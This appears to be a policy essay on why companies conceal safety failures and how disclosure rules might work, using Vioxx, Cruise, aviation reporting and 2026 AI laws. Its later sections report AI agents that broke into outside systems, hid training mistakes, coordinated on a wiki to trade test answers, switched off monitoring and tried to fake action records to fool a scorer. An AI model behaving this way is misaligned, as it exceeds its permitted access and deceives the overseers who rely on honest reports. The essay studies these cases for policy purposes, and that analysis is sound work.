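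Supporters of joint safety work reply that most of it doesn't resemble a cartel. Courts usually weigh a safety standard's benefits against its harm to competition, and sharing a newly discovered software flaw doesn't raise prices. The Forum limits its exchange to three kinds of information and restricts what recipients can do with it, partly to comply with antitrust law. Companies can also ask the Justice Department beforehand whether it would challenge a plan, although a favourable answer doesn't stop a competitor from suing.

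This reply is convincing for shared warnings and reasonably convincing for common tests. It is weakest for a joint pause, because companies that agree to release better models more slowly limit what customers can buy, much as factories would if they agreed to produce less.

Congress can remove much of the antitrust risk by passing an exemption, as it did in 2015 for companies that exchange information about cyber threats. The Defense Production Act lets officials approve some voluntary agreements between companies, and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. The government used the Act during the COVID-19 pandemic so that competing suppliers could coordinate deliveries of medical equipment. The Act requires official supervision, which the three AI companies' planned standards body would not have.

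## Why companies hide failures

Auditors and industry safety groups can do little about a failure that nobody tells them about. A company that discovers its own failure first must choose between admitting it, which is certain to harm the company, and hiding it, which risks someone else finding out.

### When hiding is cheaper

Suppose that disclosing a failure costs a company D in lost customers, lawsuits and new restrictions. If the company hides the failure, outsiders discover it with probability p, and the company then pays D plus a penalty P for hiding it. Hiding costs p(D + P) on average, so it pays when:

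p < D / (D + P)

If a company loses D = 100 by disclosing a failure, and a further P = 300 if it hides the failure and is discovered, hiding loses less on average only when the chance of discovery is below 100/400, or 25 percent. A company that expects a 40 percent chance of discovery would lose 160 on average by hiding and 100 by disclosing, so it should disclose.

If growing public anger about failures raises D to 300 while P stays the same, the threshold rises to 300/600, or 50 percent. With the same 40 percent chance of discovery, hiding costs 240 on average and disclosing costs 300, so the company is better off hiding. To bring the threshold back to 25 percent, P would also have to triple, to 900.

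Harsher reactions to failure therefore encourage companies to hide failures unless the chance of discovery or the penalty for hiding also rises. But a company that stands to lose 300 will also try harder not to fail, a benefit of harsher reactions that this calculation leaves out.

Delay can also bring in money. Suppose a company loses D if it discloses a fault, and loses a further P if it is caught hiding one. If it earns an extra B by keeping the faulty product on sale until someone discovers the fault, it does better by hiding the fault whenever the probability of discovery is below (D + B)/(D + P). When B is larger than P, this is true even if discovery is certain. The manager who makes the decision may also have left before the fault is discovered, leaving colleagues and shareholders to pay the penalty.

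### When silence gives a company away

Hiding failures may not work even if nobody discovers them, because people can treat silence as bad news. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each developed this theory in 1981. Suppose four AI companies had 0, 1, 2 and 3 serious incidents last year, and each can prove its number. If none of them publishes, customers assume that each had the average, 1.5. The companies with 0 and 1 would look better if they published, so they do. Customers then assume an average of 2.5 for the other two, so the company with 2 also publishes, and everyone can work out that the last one had 3.

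This only works if customers know that every company has a number to publish. Ronald Dye, an accounting researcher, showed in 1985 that companies can hide bad news when a silent company might have nothing to report. Suppose one silent company in ten is hiding a failure that would lower its value to customers by 100 if revealed. Customers who know this will mark down every silent company by about 10, so the one with the failure loses about 10 instead of 100.

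Customers also can't hold missing information against a company unless they notice that it is missing. In an experiment that Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin published in 2021, players could reveal or withhold a secret number, and they earned more if other players guessed high. Players with low numbers often withheld them, and the others guessed too high.

Some companies have innocent reasons for silence. Irregular, a firm that tests AI models' hacking abilities, ran tests in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real computer systems. The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* reports that Irregular declined to say whether the same flaw had affected other clients because it was still investigating. Outsiders can't tell whether there were more incidents, whether Irregular didn't yet know, or whether it had promised its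 clients confidentiality.

### Merck and the VIGOR trial

Merck had evidence of Vioxx's heart risks more than four years before it withdrew the drug. The evidence came from VIGOR, a trial designed to show that Vioxx was easier on the stomach than naproxen, an older anti-inflammatory drug. About 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis took one of the two drugs, typically for nine months. The Vioxx dose was twice the recommended maximum for long-term use. The results, which arrived in March 2000, showed that patients on Vioxx had about half as many serious stomach problems but more heart attacks than those on naproxen.

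The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the VIGOR trial that November. The article reported heart attack rates of 0.4 percent with Vioxx and 0.1 percent with naproxen, and suggested that naproxen might protect the heart. The trial could not test that explanation because no patients took a placebo. But naproxen would have had to prevent about three-quarters of heart attacks to explain the whole difference, which is far more than aspirin does.

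The published figures were also incomplete. They included 17 heart attacks among patients on Vioxx and 4 among those on naproxen, but left out three more in the Vioxx group. Those three happened after the trial stopped counting heart problems on 10 February 2000, but before it stopped counting stomach problems a month later. Including them would have raised the ratio from about four to one to five to one. It would also have weakened the article's claim that the extra risk was concentrated among patients who should already have been taking aspirin, because none of the three was in that group. In December 2005 the journal's editors published an "expression of concern", stating that at least two of the authors had known about the three heart attacks more than four months before the article was published.

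Merck and the academic authors replied that the cut-off date was part of the trial's plan and that three more cases did not change the conclusions. Merck had reported the cases to the FDA in October 2000, which made them public in February 2001. The company said it had believed the naproxen explanation because its earlier placebo trials had shown no extra risk. When a placebo trial did show harm in 2004, Merck withdrew Vioxx within days.

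Critics say Merck presented the heart attacks to doctors in the most favourable way it could, though it did not hide them from the FDA. In September 2001, the agency warned Merck that its promotion of Vioxx played down the heart findings. The drug's label did not describe them until April 2002.

The income from delay may help explain this. Merck sold roughly $10 billion of Vioxx between the VIGOR results and the withdrawal. It agreed to pay $4.85 billion in 2007 to settle most of the American lawsuits, without admitting fault, and another $950 million in 2011 over its marketing. These figures show how a company could gain from several years' delay even if it expected the truth to come out. They don't prove that playing down the risk was profitable, because sales are not profits and many patients would have stayed on Vioxx even after a clear warning. Much of the settlement money also paid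 for the harm itself, which belongs to D rather than P.

### Cruise and the pedestrian in San Francisco

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misread the collision and steered the car towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

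Cruise's staff met officials the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said they showed it a video that ended at the first stop, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had played the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate largely agreed, but found that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing it properly. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging, although more than 100 employees knew about it before the DMV meeting. The law firm blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to deceive them.

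The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing the safety of the cars and the company's misrepresentations. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later, and its chief executive resigned in November. The company paid small fines of $112,500 to California's utilities regulator, $1.5 million to the federal road safety agency, and $500,000 in a criminal case after admitting that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. General Motors cited the cost and growing competition, so the crash was probably only part of the reason.

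Under the model, Cruise should have told officials everything. The taxi had recorded the crash, firefighters had freed the victim, and the DMV had the full video within two weeks, so p was close to 1. D might have been modest, because another driver had caused the first collision. Cruise's leaders seem to have misjudged the situation rather than calculated that they would get away with it. The law firm found that they were preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed their car for the initial impact.

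Waymo kept its permits. California's utilities regulator briefly suspended the company's request to expand, then approved service in Los Angeles and on the San Francisco Peninsula on 1 March 2024. Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone that June, and by August it was providing more than 100,000 paid rides a week across its cities. Cruise's lack of candour may have helped Waymo, because officials could blame part of the problem on one company's behaviour rather than on self-driving cars in general.

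### AI failures that the developers missed

An AI company can't disclose a failure it hasn't noticed. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents on a page it set up after the July 2026 break-in. According to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), most of them happened in May or June. The four newest cases were all from June, and OpenAI didn't learn of three of them until August or September.

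| Incident | When it happened | When OpenAI knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | 9–13 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Medicare breach | 19 June | By 12 August | 23 September |
| Agent spends money from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | September | Mid-October |
| Agents use a German wiki as a message board | 24 May–22 June | Unclear | 4 September, from outside researchers |

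While OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, models wrote instructions to themselves to conceal mistakes. A monitor that checked 20 percent of the samples caught this six weeks later, Lemieux and Abouzeid report. Partial coverage alone may not explain the delay. If the monitor detected the behaviour in every sample it checked that contained it, the chance of missing all of ten separate examples would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent, and of missing all of thirty, about 0.1 percent. The behaviour may have been rare at first, or the monitor may have failed to detect it in some of the samples it checked.

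A company can have an incentive not to look for its own failures. Suppose it loses 100 when a failure becomes public (D) and another 300 if it hid the failure (P), and outsiders have a 50 percent chance of discovering it. The company loses 100 if it discloses the failure, an average of 200 if it hides it, and an average of only 50 if it never learns of it. Not knowing therefore leads to the smallest loss, unless courts or customers also punish the company for failing to look, or the undetected failure leads to a worse one. There is no evidence that OpenAI limited its monitoring for this reason. A simpler explanation is that monitoring uses a lot of computing power.

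### The Medicare breach and other delays

The best evidence of delay is almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct what happened after an OpenAI agent, asked to research medical spending, got into Medicare's statistics portal on 19 June.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days later, after searching billions of past runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, 29 days after that, on 10 September. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff first saw it nearly 36 hours later. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent.

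Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, complained that OpenAI had taken too long, and Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) described the wait as nearly three months. OpenAI may not have detected the breach until August, which would account for about two-thirds of that time. The 29 days after that are harder to excuse. OpenAI said it notified affected organisations on a rolling basis, starting with cases in which its models might have bypassed security controls (*OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens*, 2026). The Medicare breach belonged in that first group. OpenAI had dozens of organisations to contact and needed to check what its agents had done, but it could have sent a brief warning first.

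The Australian government had its own reasons to control when the breach was announced. The messages show that staff worried OpenAI would announce it before the government was ready.

On 16 September OpenAI set itself deadlines for reporting misaligned behaviour. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, explain that any employee can flag a case for the safety and alignment teams to review. The company then has six business days to publish a case that is ready for disclosure, and 12 to publish one that needs a minor investigation. Complicated cases, usually those involving other organisations, take longer, and security or legal obligations can delay the details. A case like the Medicare breach would therefore probably fall into the slowest category, though OpenAI may issue an initial notice before it finishes investigating. The deadlines also can't help until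 somebody notices the incident.

### The German wiki and the search for more

Proving deliberate concealment means showing that a company knew about a failure and chose to keep it quiet. The closest case in 2026 involved DSEwiki, a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. AI agents had left roughly 17,000 posts there, many of them to trade answers to a timed test. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported this on 4 September. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). It said it had considered the posts a case of misalignment, not a security incident.

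That distinction mattered because companies have established procedures for disclosing security breaches, whereas AI companies had no common rule for disclosing misaligned behaviour. But OpenAI itself decided which label applied. TNW pointed out that OpenAI had not said publicly when it learned of the episode or why it thought disclosure was unnecessary. If OpenAI already knew in July, its staff could have used the wiki as a precedent when they investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Without that information, deliberate concealment is possible but unproven.

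The wiki report also prompted volunteers to search for other sites that agents had used. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) recounts that within hours, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, a German AI researcher, was sharing other sites where agents had posted. He had given the researchers' data to his own AI agent and told it to look for similar traces. The Express Tribune (2026) reported that Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a Californian non-profit, had counted 18 previously undisclosed websites that agents used between May and July.

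The most detailed outside work came from Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that studies AI behaviour. For *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) searched the public records of a web security service. They found that agents looking up ordinary statistics had tried to hack three data providers in May and June: the University of New Mexico's digital library, Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. None of the attempts appears to have succeeded. The researchers linked two of them to OpenAI's agents through shared targets, methods and timing. They traced similar activity back to 6 March, four months before the Hugging Face break-in, and found weaker signs of it from November 2025.

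A week later, Transluce's *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (2026) described failed attempts on the US Department of Education and Canada's national archive. Transluce found no case in which agents had reached non-public information, and did not confidently attribute the Canadian attempts to OpenAI.

A small team was able to find public evidence of the attempts within weeks, which makes OpenAI's earlier failure to notice them harder to defend. But OpenAI may not have known about the attempts, so these findings don't show that it was hiding them. It is also easier for an outsider to know what to look for after reading about one group of agents.

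Public records may be incomplete, and they rarely identify who was running an agent. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists an October post by a volunteer about other developers' models, including Grok 4.5, trying to get around a US government website's restrictions during benchmark tests. A model's developer may not know about such a test if someone else ran it.

### What the disclosures left out

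A prompt disclosure can still mislead, as the VIGOR article did. On 30 July Anthropic described its own incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It mainly blamed the test's software and set-up, partly because the models had written that they were in a simulation. In September, after further study, Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that convenient belief. Anthropic's first explanation, like Merck's, was more favourable to its product, but unlike Merck, Anthropic published a less flattering one itself within six weeks.

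The narrow outside inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in also left gaps. Redwood Research noted that the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July, but the inquiry did not cover it. METR added that the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had not set out to confirm its claims.

OpenAI's later notices often withheld the names of affected organisations. Anonymity can protect an organisation whose systems are still vulnerable, but it also makes OpenAI's account harder for outsiders to check.

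### Why companies disclosed more than the law required

In September, Fortune (2026) found no American law that required OpenAI to disclose incidents like the one on the wiki, though the European Union's AI Act might. Yet OpenAI published many cases that outsiders would probably never have discovered, such as models writing instructions to themselves during training. The simple model predicts that a company will stay silent when discovery is that unlikely, so something else must have affected OpenAI's decision.

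OpenAI may have expected a higher chance of discovery than these cases suggest. On 4 August several US states demanded its records of any earlier incident in which its models or agents had entered a computer system without authorisation, according to the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026). Employees could talk to reporters, and volunteers were already finding new sites. The penalty for hiding an incident had probably risen too. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors can sue a company that conceals a serious problem from them.

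Disclosure had probably also become less damaging. The Hugging Face break-in had already hurt OpenAI's reputation and exposed it to lawsuits, so disclosing a smaller incident did little further harm. The same may have been true for Anthropic, which disclosed its break-ins nine days after OpenAI's announcement, when it would no longer be the only company with rogue agents. A strong public reaction to the first failure can therefore make the next few easier to admit, even if it makes companies more secretive in the long run.

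Openness can also earn a company some credit. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the AI newsletter thezvi, praised OpenAI for describing one set of problems in detail, though he criticised its handling of its models' misalignment in the same piece. Companies that disclose early can also influence the rules. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company hoped its disclosures would "inform shared standards and regulations". Chen also called it important to share what OpenAI was learning, a motive that may be sincere but that the model does not include.

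Voluntary disclosure can make the most open company look like the most dangerous one. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue that predates the July break-in, includes 24 incidents from public sources, 21 from documents Anthropic had published about its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Companies shared two more on condition of anonymity. Ranking developers by this list would put Anthropic last for safety, but the counts mostly reflect how much each company chose to publish.

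## Rules that make companies report failures

OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered much of what the public knows about their failures, and they could stop doing so. Governments can make disclosure more dependable in three ways. A duty to report makes it an offence not to disclose a failure. A safe harbour protects those who report a failure from some or all penalties for it. Independent detection relies on inspectors, investigators or outside researchers to find failures, whether or not the company admits them.

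### How the tools change the choice

Suppose, as before, that a company loses 100 if it discloses a failure and 400 if it hides the failure and is discovered. Hiding is cheaper on average when the chance of discovery, p, is below 25 percent. Now suppose that 60 of the 100 consists of fines and other official penalties, and the other 40 comes from lost customers. A safe harbour that waives the 60 brings the cost of reporting down to 40, while discovered hiding still costs 400. Hiding now pays only when:

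p < 40 / 400 = 10 percent

A company that expects a 15 percent chance of discovery would lose 60 on average by hiding a failure. It would therefore hide it if reporting cost 100, but report it if reporting cost 40.

A duty to report can have the same effect by penalising companies that stay silent. If a fine for not reporting raised the cost of being caught hiding a failure from 400 to 1,000, the threshold would fall to 100/1,000, again 10 percent. Independent detection raises p, the chance of discovery, without changing the threshold. If p were 30 percent, the company would report even without a safe harbour or a larger fine.

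### Aviation's confidential reports

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood their clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

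The FAA started a programme for reporting such near misses in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and anyone else involved in a flight can use the resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA's analysts, many of them former pilots and controllers, may phone whoever filed a report to ask for details. They then remove the names and send back a dated slip as proof of filing.

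That slip can save a pilot's licence. If the FAA later finds that the pilot broke a rule, it will record the violation but waive the fine or suspension, provided that:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years;
- the pilot filed the report within 10 days.

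NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached. Airlines and pilots must report accidents separately by law.

NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has collected more than two million. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, a comparison of 11 American reporting systems by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, credits NASA's with significantly improving the safety culture of aviation. But the reports can't show how often pilots make mistakes. A pilot has the most to gain from filing when a controller has probably noticed the error, so mistakes that nobody else saw may go unreported.

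Since November 2015, a single European Union regulation has covered both compulsory and voluntary reports in aviation. Pilots, controllers, engineers and other staff must report events on a set list within 72 hours, and their employer then has another 72 hours to tell the national authority. Anyone can report other events voluntarily. The regulation covers anything that endangered an aircraft or could endanger one if not corrected, so near misses count.

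European employers may not punish staff for what they report, and governments may not prosecute an unintentional breach that they learned of only through a report. Staff lose this protection if they committed wilful misconduct, or if they seriously disregarded an obvious risk and profoundly failed in their professional responsibility.

Both systems mainly protect individuals, but the AI laws put the duty to report on companies. Another FAA programme is a closer precedent for AI. An airline that discovers its own violation can avoid a fine by reporting it before the FAA finds out and by fixing the cause. An AI version of NASA's system would protect people such as the on-call staff at OpenAI who knew about the agents' message board in June.

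### Why most drug side effects go unreported

American drug companies must report the serious, unexpected side effects they learn about, but doctors and patients don't have to tell the company or the FDA about the ones they see. In 2006 Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir, two British drug safety researchers, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had compared the number of side effects reported with the number researchers found by other means. In the median study, 94 percent of cases had gone unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82 to 98 percent.

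In general practice, serious side effects were reported somewhat more often, but the median study still found that 80 percent went unreported. In hospitals, the median was 95 percent even for serious side effects.

Reporting takes time, and doctors often can't tell that a drug caused a patient's problem. A pilot usually knows about flying at the wrong altitude, but a doctor whose 70-year-old patient had a heart attack in 2002 had little reason to blame Vioxx. Fear of punishment can't be the main reason doctors don't report because, according to Gailmard and colleagues, American doctors who report voluntarily already have some protection from lawsuits.

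Drug regulators therefore also look for harm themselves. The FDA and the CDC search large collections of medical records for illnesses that are more common among people who took a particular drug or vaccine. Gailmard and colleagues describe a project called RADAR, in which university researchers investigated individual cases and found dangerous reactions to cancer drugs and blood thinners that trials and routine reports had missed.

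AI developers have the same difficulty as doctors, so a safe harbour alone would still miss the failures they haven't noticed.

### The AI rules in December 2026

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its reporting duty covers "critical safety incidents", of which there are four kinds:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, and people are hurt or killed;
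- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and people are hurt or killed;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to produce that behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage.

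According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, any developer of a frontier model must report failures, whatever its size. The law firm O'Melveny says the fines apply only to large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Large developers must also regularly send the state their assessments of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. In announcing the law, the Governor of California (2025) highlighted that members of the public can also report incidents and that employees who disclose serious dangers have legal protection.

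New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition of an incident but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Companies will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A report needs to give only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to the insurance and risk publisher IRMI. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that amendments signed in March 2026 cut the maximum fines by 90%. The state's financial regulator can write more detailed rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

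*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reporting systems in the EU's AI Act. Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, but the EU has postponed most of the rules for these systems to December 2027 or August 2028. Article 55, which matters more for frontier AI, requires companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for meeting this requirement. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, but the Act still applies to it.

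| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act, Article 55, and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duty since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Who reports | All frontier developers | All frontier developers | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| What counts | Death, injury or catastrophic harm, or certain kinds of deception | Same as California | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law |
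| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Near misses | Only through the deception category | Only through the deception category | Only as background to a serious incident |

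The American fines are too small to matter much by themselves. Suppose that disclosing an incident would cost a company $100 million in lost business. If the company hides the incident and is caught, it loses the same $100 million and pays a $1 million fine. Hiding is then cheaper on average unless the chance of discovery is above about 99 percent. Under the maximum European fine, which is $900 million for a company with $30 billion in annual turnover, the threshold falls to 10 percent. A company caught hiding an incident in California could also face lawsuits from investors and the state, so its threshold would be below 99 percent.

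The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) examined 24 countries' arrangements as of 31 August and found that fewer than 30 percent had reasonably stable systems for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

### Whether the July 2026 break-in had to be reported

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, testified that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply.

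In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) went through that category one condition at a time. They wrote the paper in July, when little information was public.

The first condition is that the model deceived its developer. Arnold and Llerena thought this was possible because the agents had got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information. But the agents might simply have used every available method without trying to hide anything.

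The second condition is that the deception happened outside a test designed to produce it. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena disagree, and their reading is closer to the law's wording, which excludes only tests designed to elicit "this behavior". OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking on practice targets, not to see whether its agents would deceive it or attack a real company.

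The third condition, a materially higher catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. An attack that hurt nobody and did limited damage was far less severe than one that kills 50 people, and almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the risk somewhat.

On 26 August, after Snow had testified, METR strengthened the case for reporting by publishing its finding that the agents wanted to fool OpenAI's scorer. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, METR also found that agents in about 7 percent of the transcripts tested ways to fake the record of their own actions. These findings are much better evidence of deception than anyone outside OpenAI had in July. The third condition remains unresolved, though one could argue that hundreds of agents cooperating to deceive their developer is just the kind of warning the category was meant to catch.

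The definition is flawed because it makes a company judge, before it has finished investigating, whether its model was deceptive and how much the catastrophic risk has risen. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July, so a report to California would have been due by 4 August, three weeks before METR's findings came out. Arnold and Llerena object that a reporting law should produce information about deception and risk instead of requiring the company to have it already.

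The law did not cover the break-in, which was typical. Lemieux and Abouzeid concluded that nearly all of the 18 incidents they studied appear to fall outside it, though they left the final answer to lawyers. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. If a company sends the state no report, it may have had no qualifying incident, or it may have broken the law by not reporting one.

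Europe's rules are a better fit, but they may not cover the break-in either. The code of practice gives companies five days to report serious incidents that involve cyberattacks, but an incident counts only if it caused one of the listed harms. It is debatable whether unauthorised access to a company's servers is serious harm to property. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed five customer datasets. If those contained Europeans' personal data, the break-in might count as a breach of fundamental rights law. OpenAI could also argue that the Act does not yet apply to a research model it had never put on the market, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which took a small part in the attack, went on sale that month.

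Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the break-in. That bill's reportable incidents included a model acting on its own without a user's request, even if nobody was hurt. But the incident still had to increase the risk of mass casualties or similar harm, so companies could have had much the same argument about it.

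A broader law would have made little difference to the news of the break-in, because OpenAI announced it a day after making the connection. The law could have mattered more in May, when staff saw an agent reach the internet. Under a definition like the one in European aviation, OpenAI would have had to report that near miss within days, about six weeks before the attack. A broader law could also have sped up OpenAI's warning to Australia about the Medicare breach.

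OpenAI now wants SB 53 strengthened too. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* links the request to the fact that none of the summer's break-ins had triggered the law.

### A test of reporting thresholds

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested which AI incidents a set of reporting thresholds would catch. They wrote eight criteria, based on AI laws and on rules from public health, finance and other fields, and applied them to ten incidents. Each incident could lead to an international response ("escalate"), a warning to other countries ("alert") or no action ("discard").

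| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | State-sponsored hacking with AI; sexual deepfakes made with Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; two Russian influence campaigns |
| Alert (2) | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; an agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer |
| Discard (3) | An alleged plot to make ricin; military targeting with AI; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn police about a future school shooter |

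The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events with a clear cause, and less well when harm accumulated from many small cases. For example, xAI's chatbot Grok was producing about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at the peak. No single image would have met the severity threshold, so the researchers had to assess the images as a group. SB 53 has no provision for grouping cases this way, whereas EU financial rules require banks to combine computer failures that have the same cause.

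The exposed database shows that a near miss can qualify. Security researchers got into it in under three minutes and found about 1.5 million access tokens, which work like passwords. California's definition would not cover a case like this, in which little harm occurred but a criminal could have caused a great deal.

Gomez and colleagues also argue that companies should have to report some events before anyone is hurt, just as countries must tell the World Health Organization about a single case of smallpox. Their list includes a developer losing control of its model. The July break-in happened after their analysis, which covers the laws as of April 2026, but it would probably have met that criterion at once.

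The study can't show how many incidents California's or Europe's rules would miss, because it tested the researchers' own criteria on incidents they had chosen, with no agreed list of right answers. Much also depends on judgement. For example, the paper reports that the deepfakes and the psychological harm passed the severity threshold, which requires level 4, but also that neither scored above level 3 in any single category of harm.

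Researchers disagree about which failures companies should have to report. Gailmard and colleagues would start by requiring reports of only a narrow set of severe events and leave the rest to voluntary reporting, because too many minor reports can obscure the important ones. Arnold and Llerena would require short reports of anything unexpected that reveals dangerous abilities or a security failure. The second approach seems more practical for frontier AI, at least at first, because there are only a few developers, and NASA reads about 100,000 aviation reports a year.

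Gailmard and colleagues designed their proposal for harm that appears after a product's release. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom had commissioned, also recommended a reporting system for AI already in use. Most of the 2026 break-ins happened during training and testing, so rules designed for released products would miss many of them.

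### Whether a safe harbour excuses negligence

A safe harbour that lets a company escape punishment by reporting a failure also gives it less reason to be careful. Suppose a company has a 20 percent chance of a failure each year and could halve it by spending 5 on better safeguards. It expects a 15 percent chance that outsiders will discover a failure it hides. Without a safe harbour, it would hide a failure, at an average cost of 60. With one, it would report the failure, at a cost of 40. The safeguards would therefore save it 6 on average without the safe harbour, which is more than they cost, but only 4 with it.

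| Rule | Yearly cost without safeguards | Yearly cost with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| No safe harbour | 0.2 × 60 = 12 | 5 + 0.1 × 60 = 11 |
| Safe harbour for everyone | 0.2 × 40 = 8 | 5 + 0.1 × 40 = 9 |
| Safe harbour only for companies with safeguards | 0.2 × 60 = 12 | 5 + 0.1 × 40 = 9 |

Without a safe harbour, the company buys the safeguards but hides its failures. If the safe harbour covers every company, it reports its failures but no longer buys the safeguards. If only careful companies qualify, it buys the safeguards and reports its failures. This is why aviation's protections exclude deliberate violations and gross negligence, and why Gailmard and colleagues would exclude wilful negligence from a safe harbour for AI.

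Because of the exclusion, a company that knows it was careless gains nothing by reporting a failure. The worst failures are therefore the least likely to be reported, and regulators need another way to find them. Deciding what counts as careless is also harder in AI than in aviation, which has detailed rules for pilots to follow. For example, OpenAI's staff saw warning signs in May and June and let the tests continue. A regulator could call that negligence or an honest misjudgement, and a company that can't predict the answer may decide not to report the failure.

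A safe harbour also shouldn't cancel what the company owes its victims. The FAA's waiver covers only the agency's own fines and suspensions, so an injured passenger can still sue the airline.

### Whether public reports invite overreaction

A company's disclosures can be used against it. When California sued OpenAI in November, the complaint cited the company's admission that its agents had switched off monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that while reporting stays voluntary, companies that share information will face more scrutiny than those that don't. Requiring every company to report would reduce this disadvantage.

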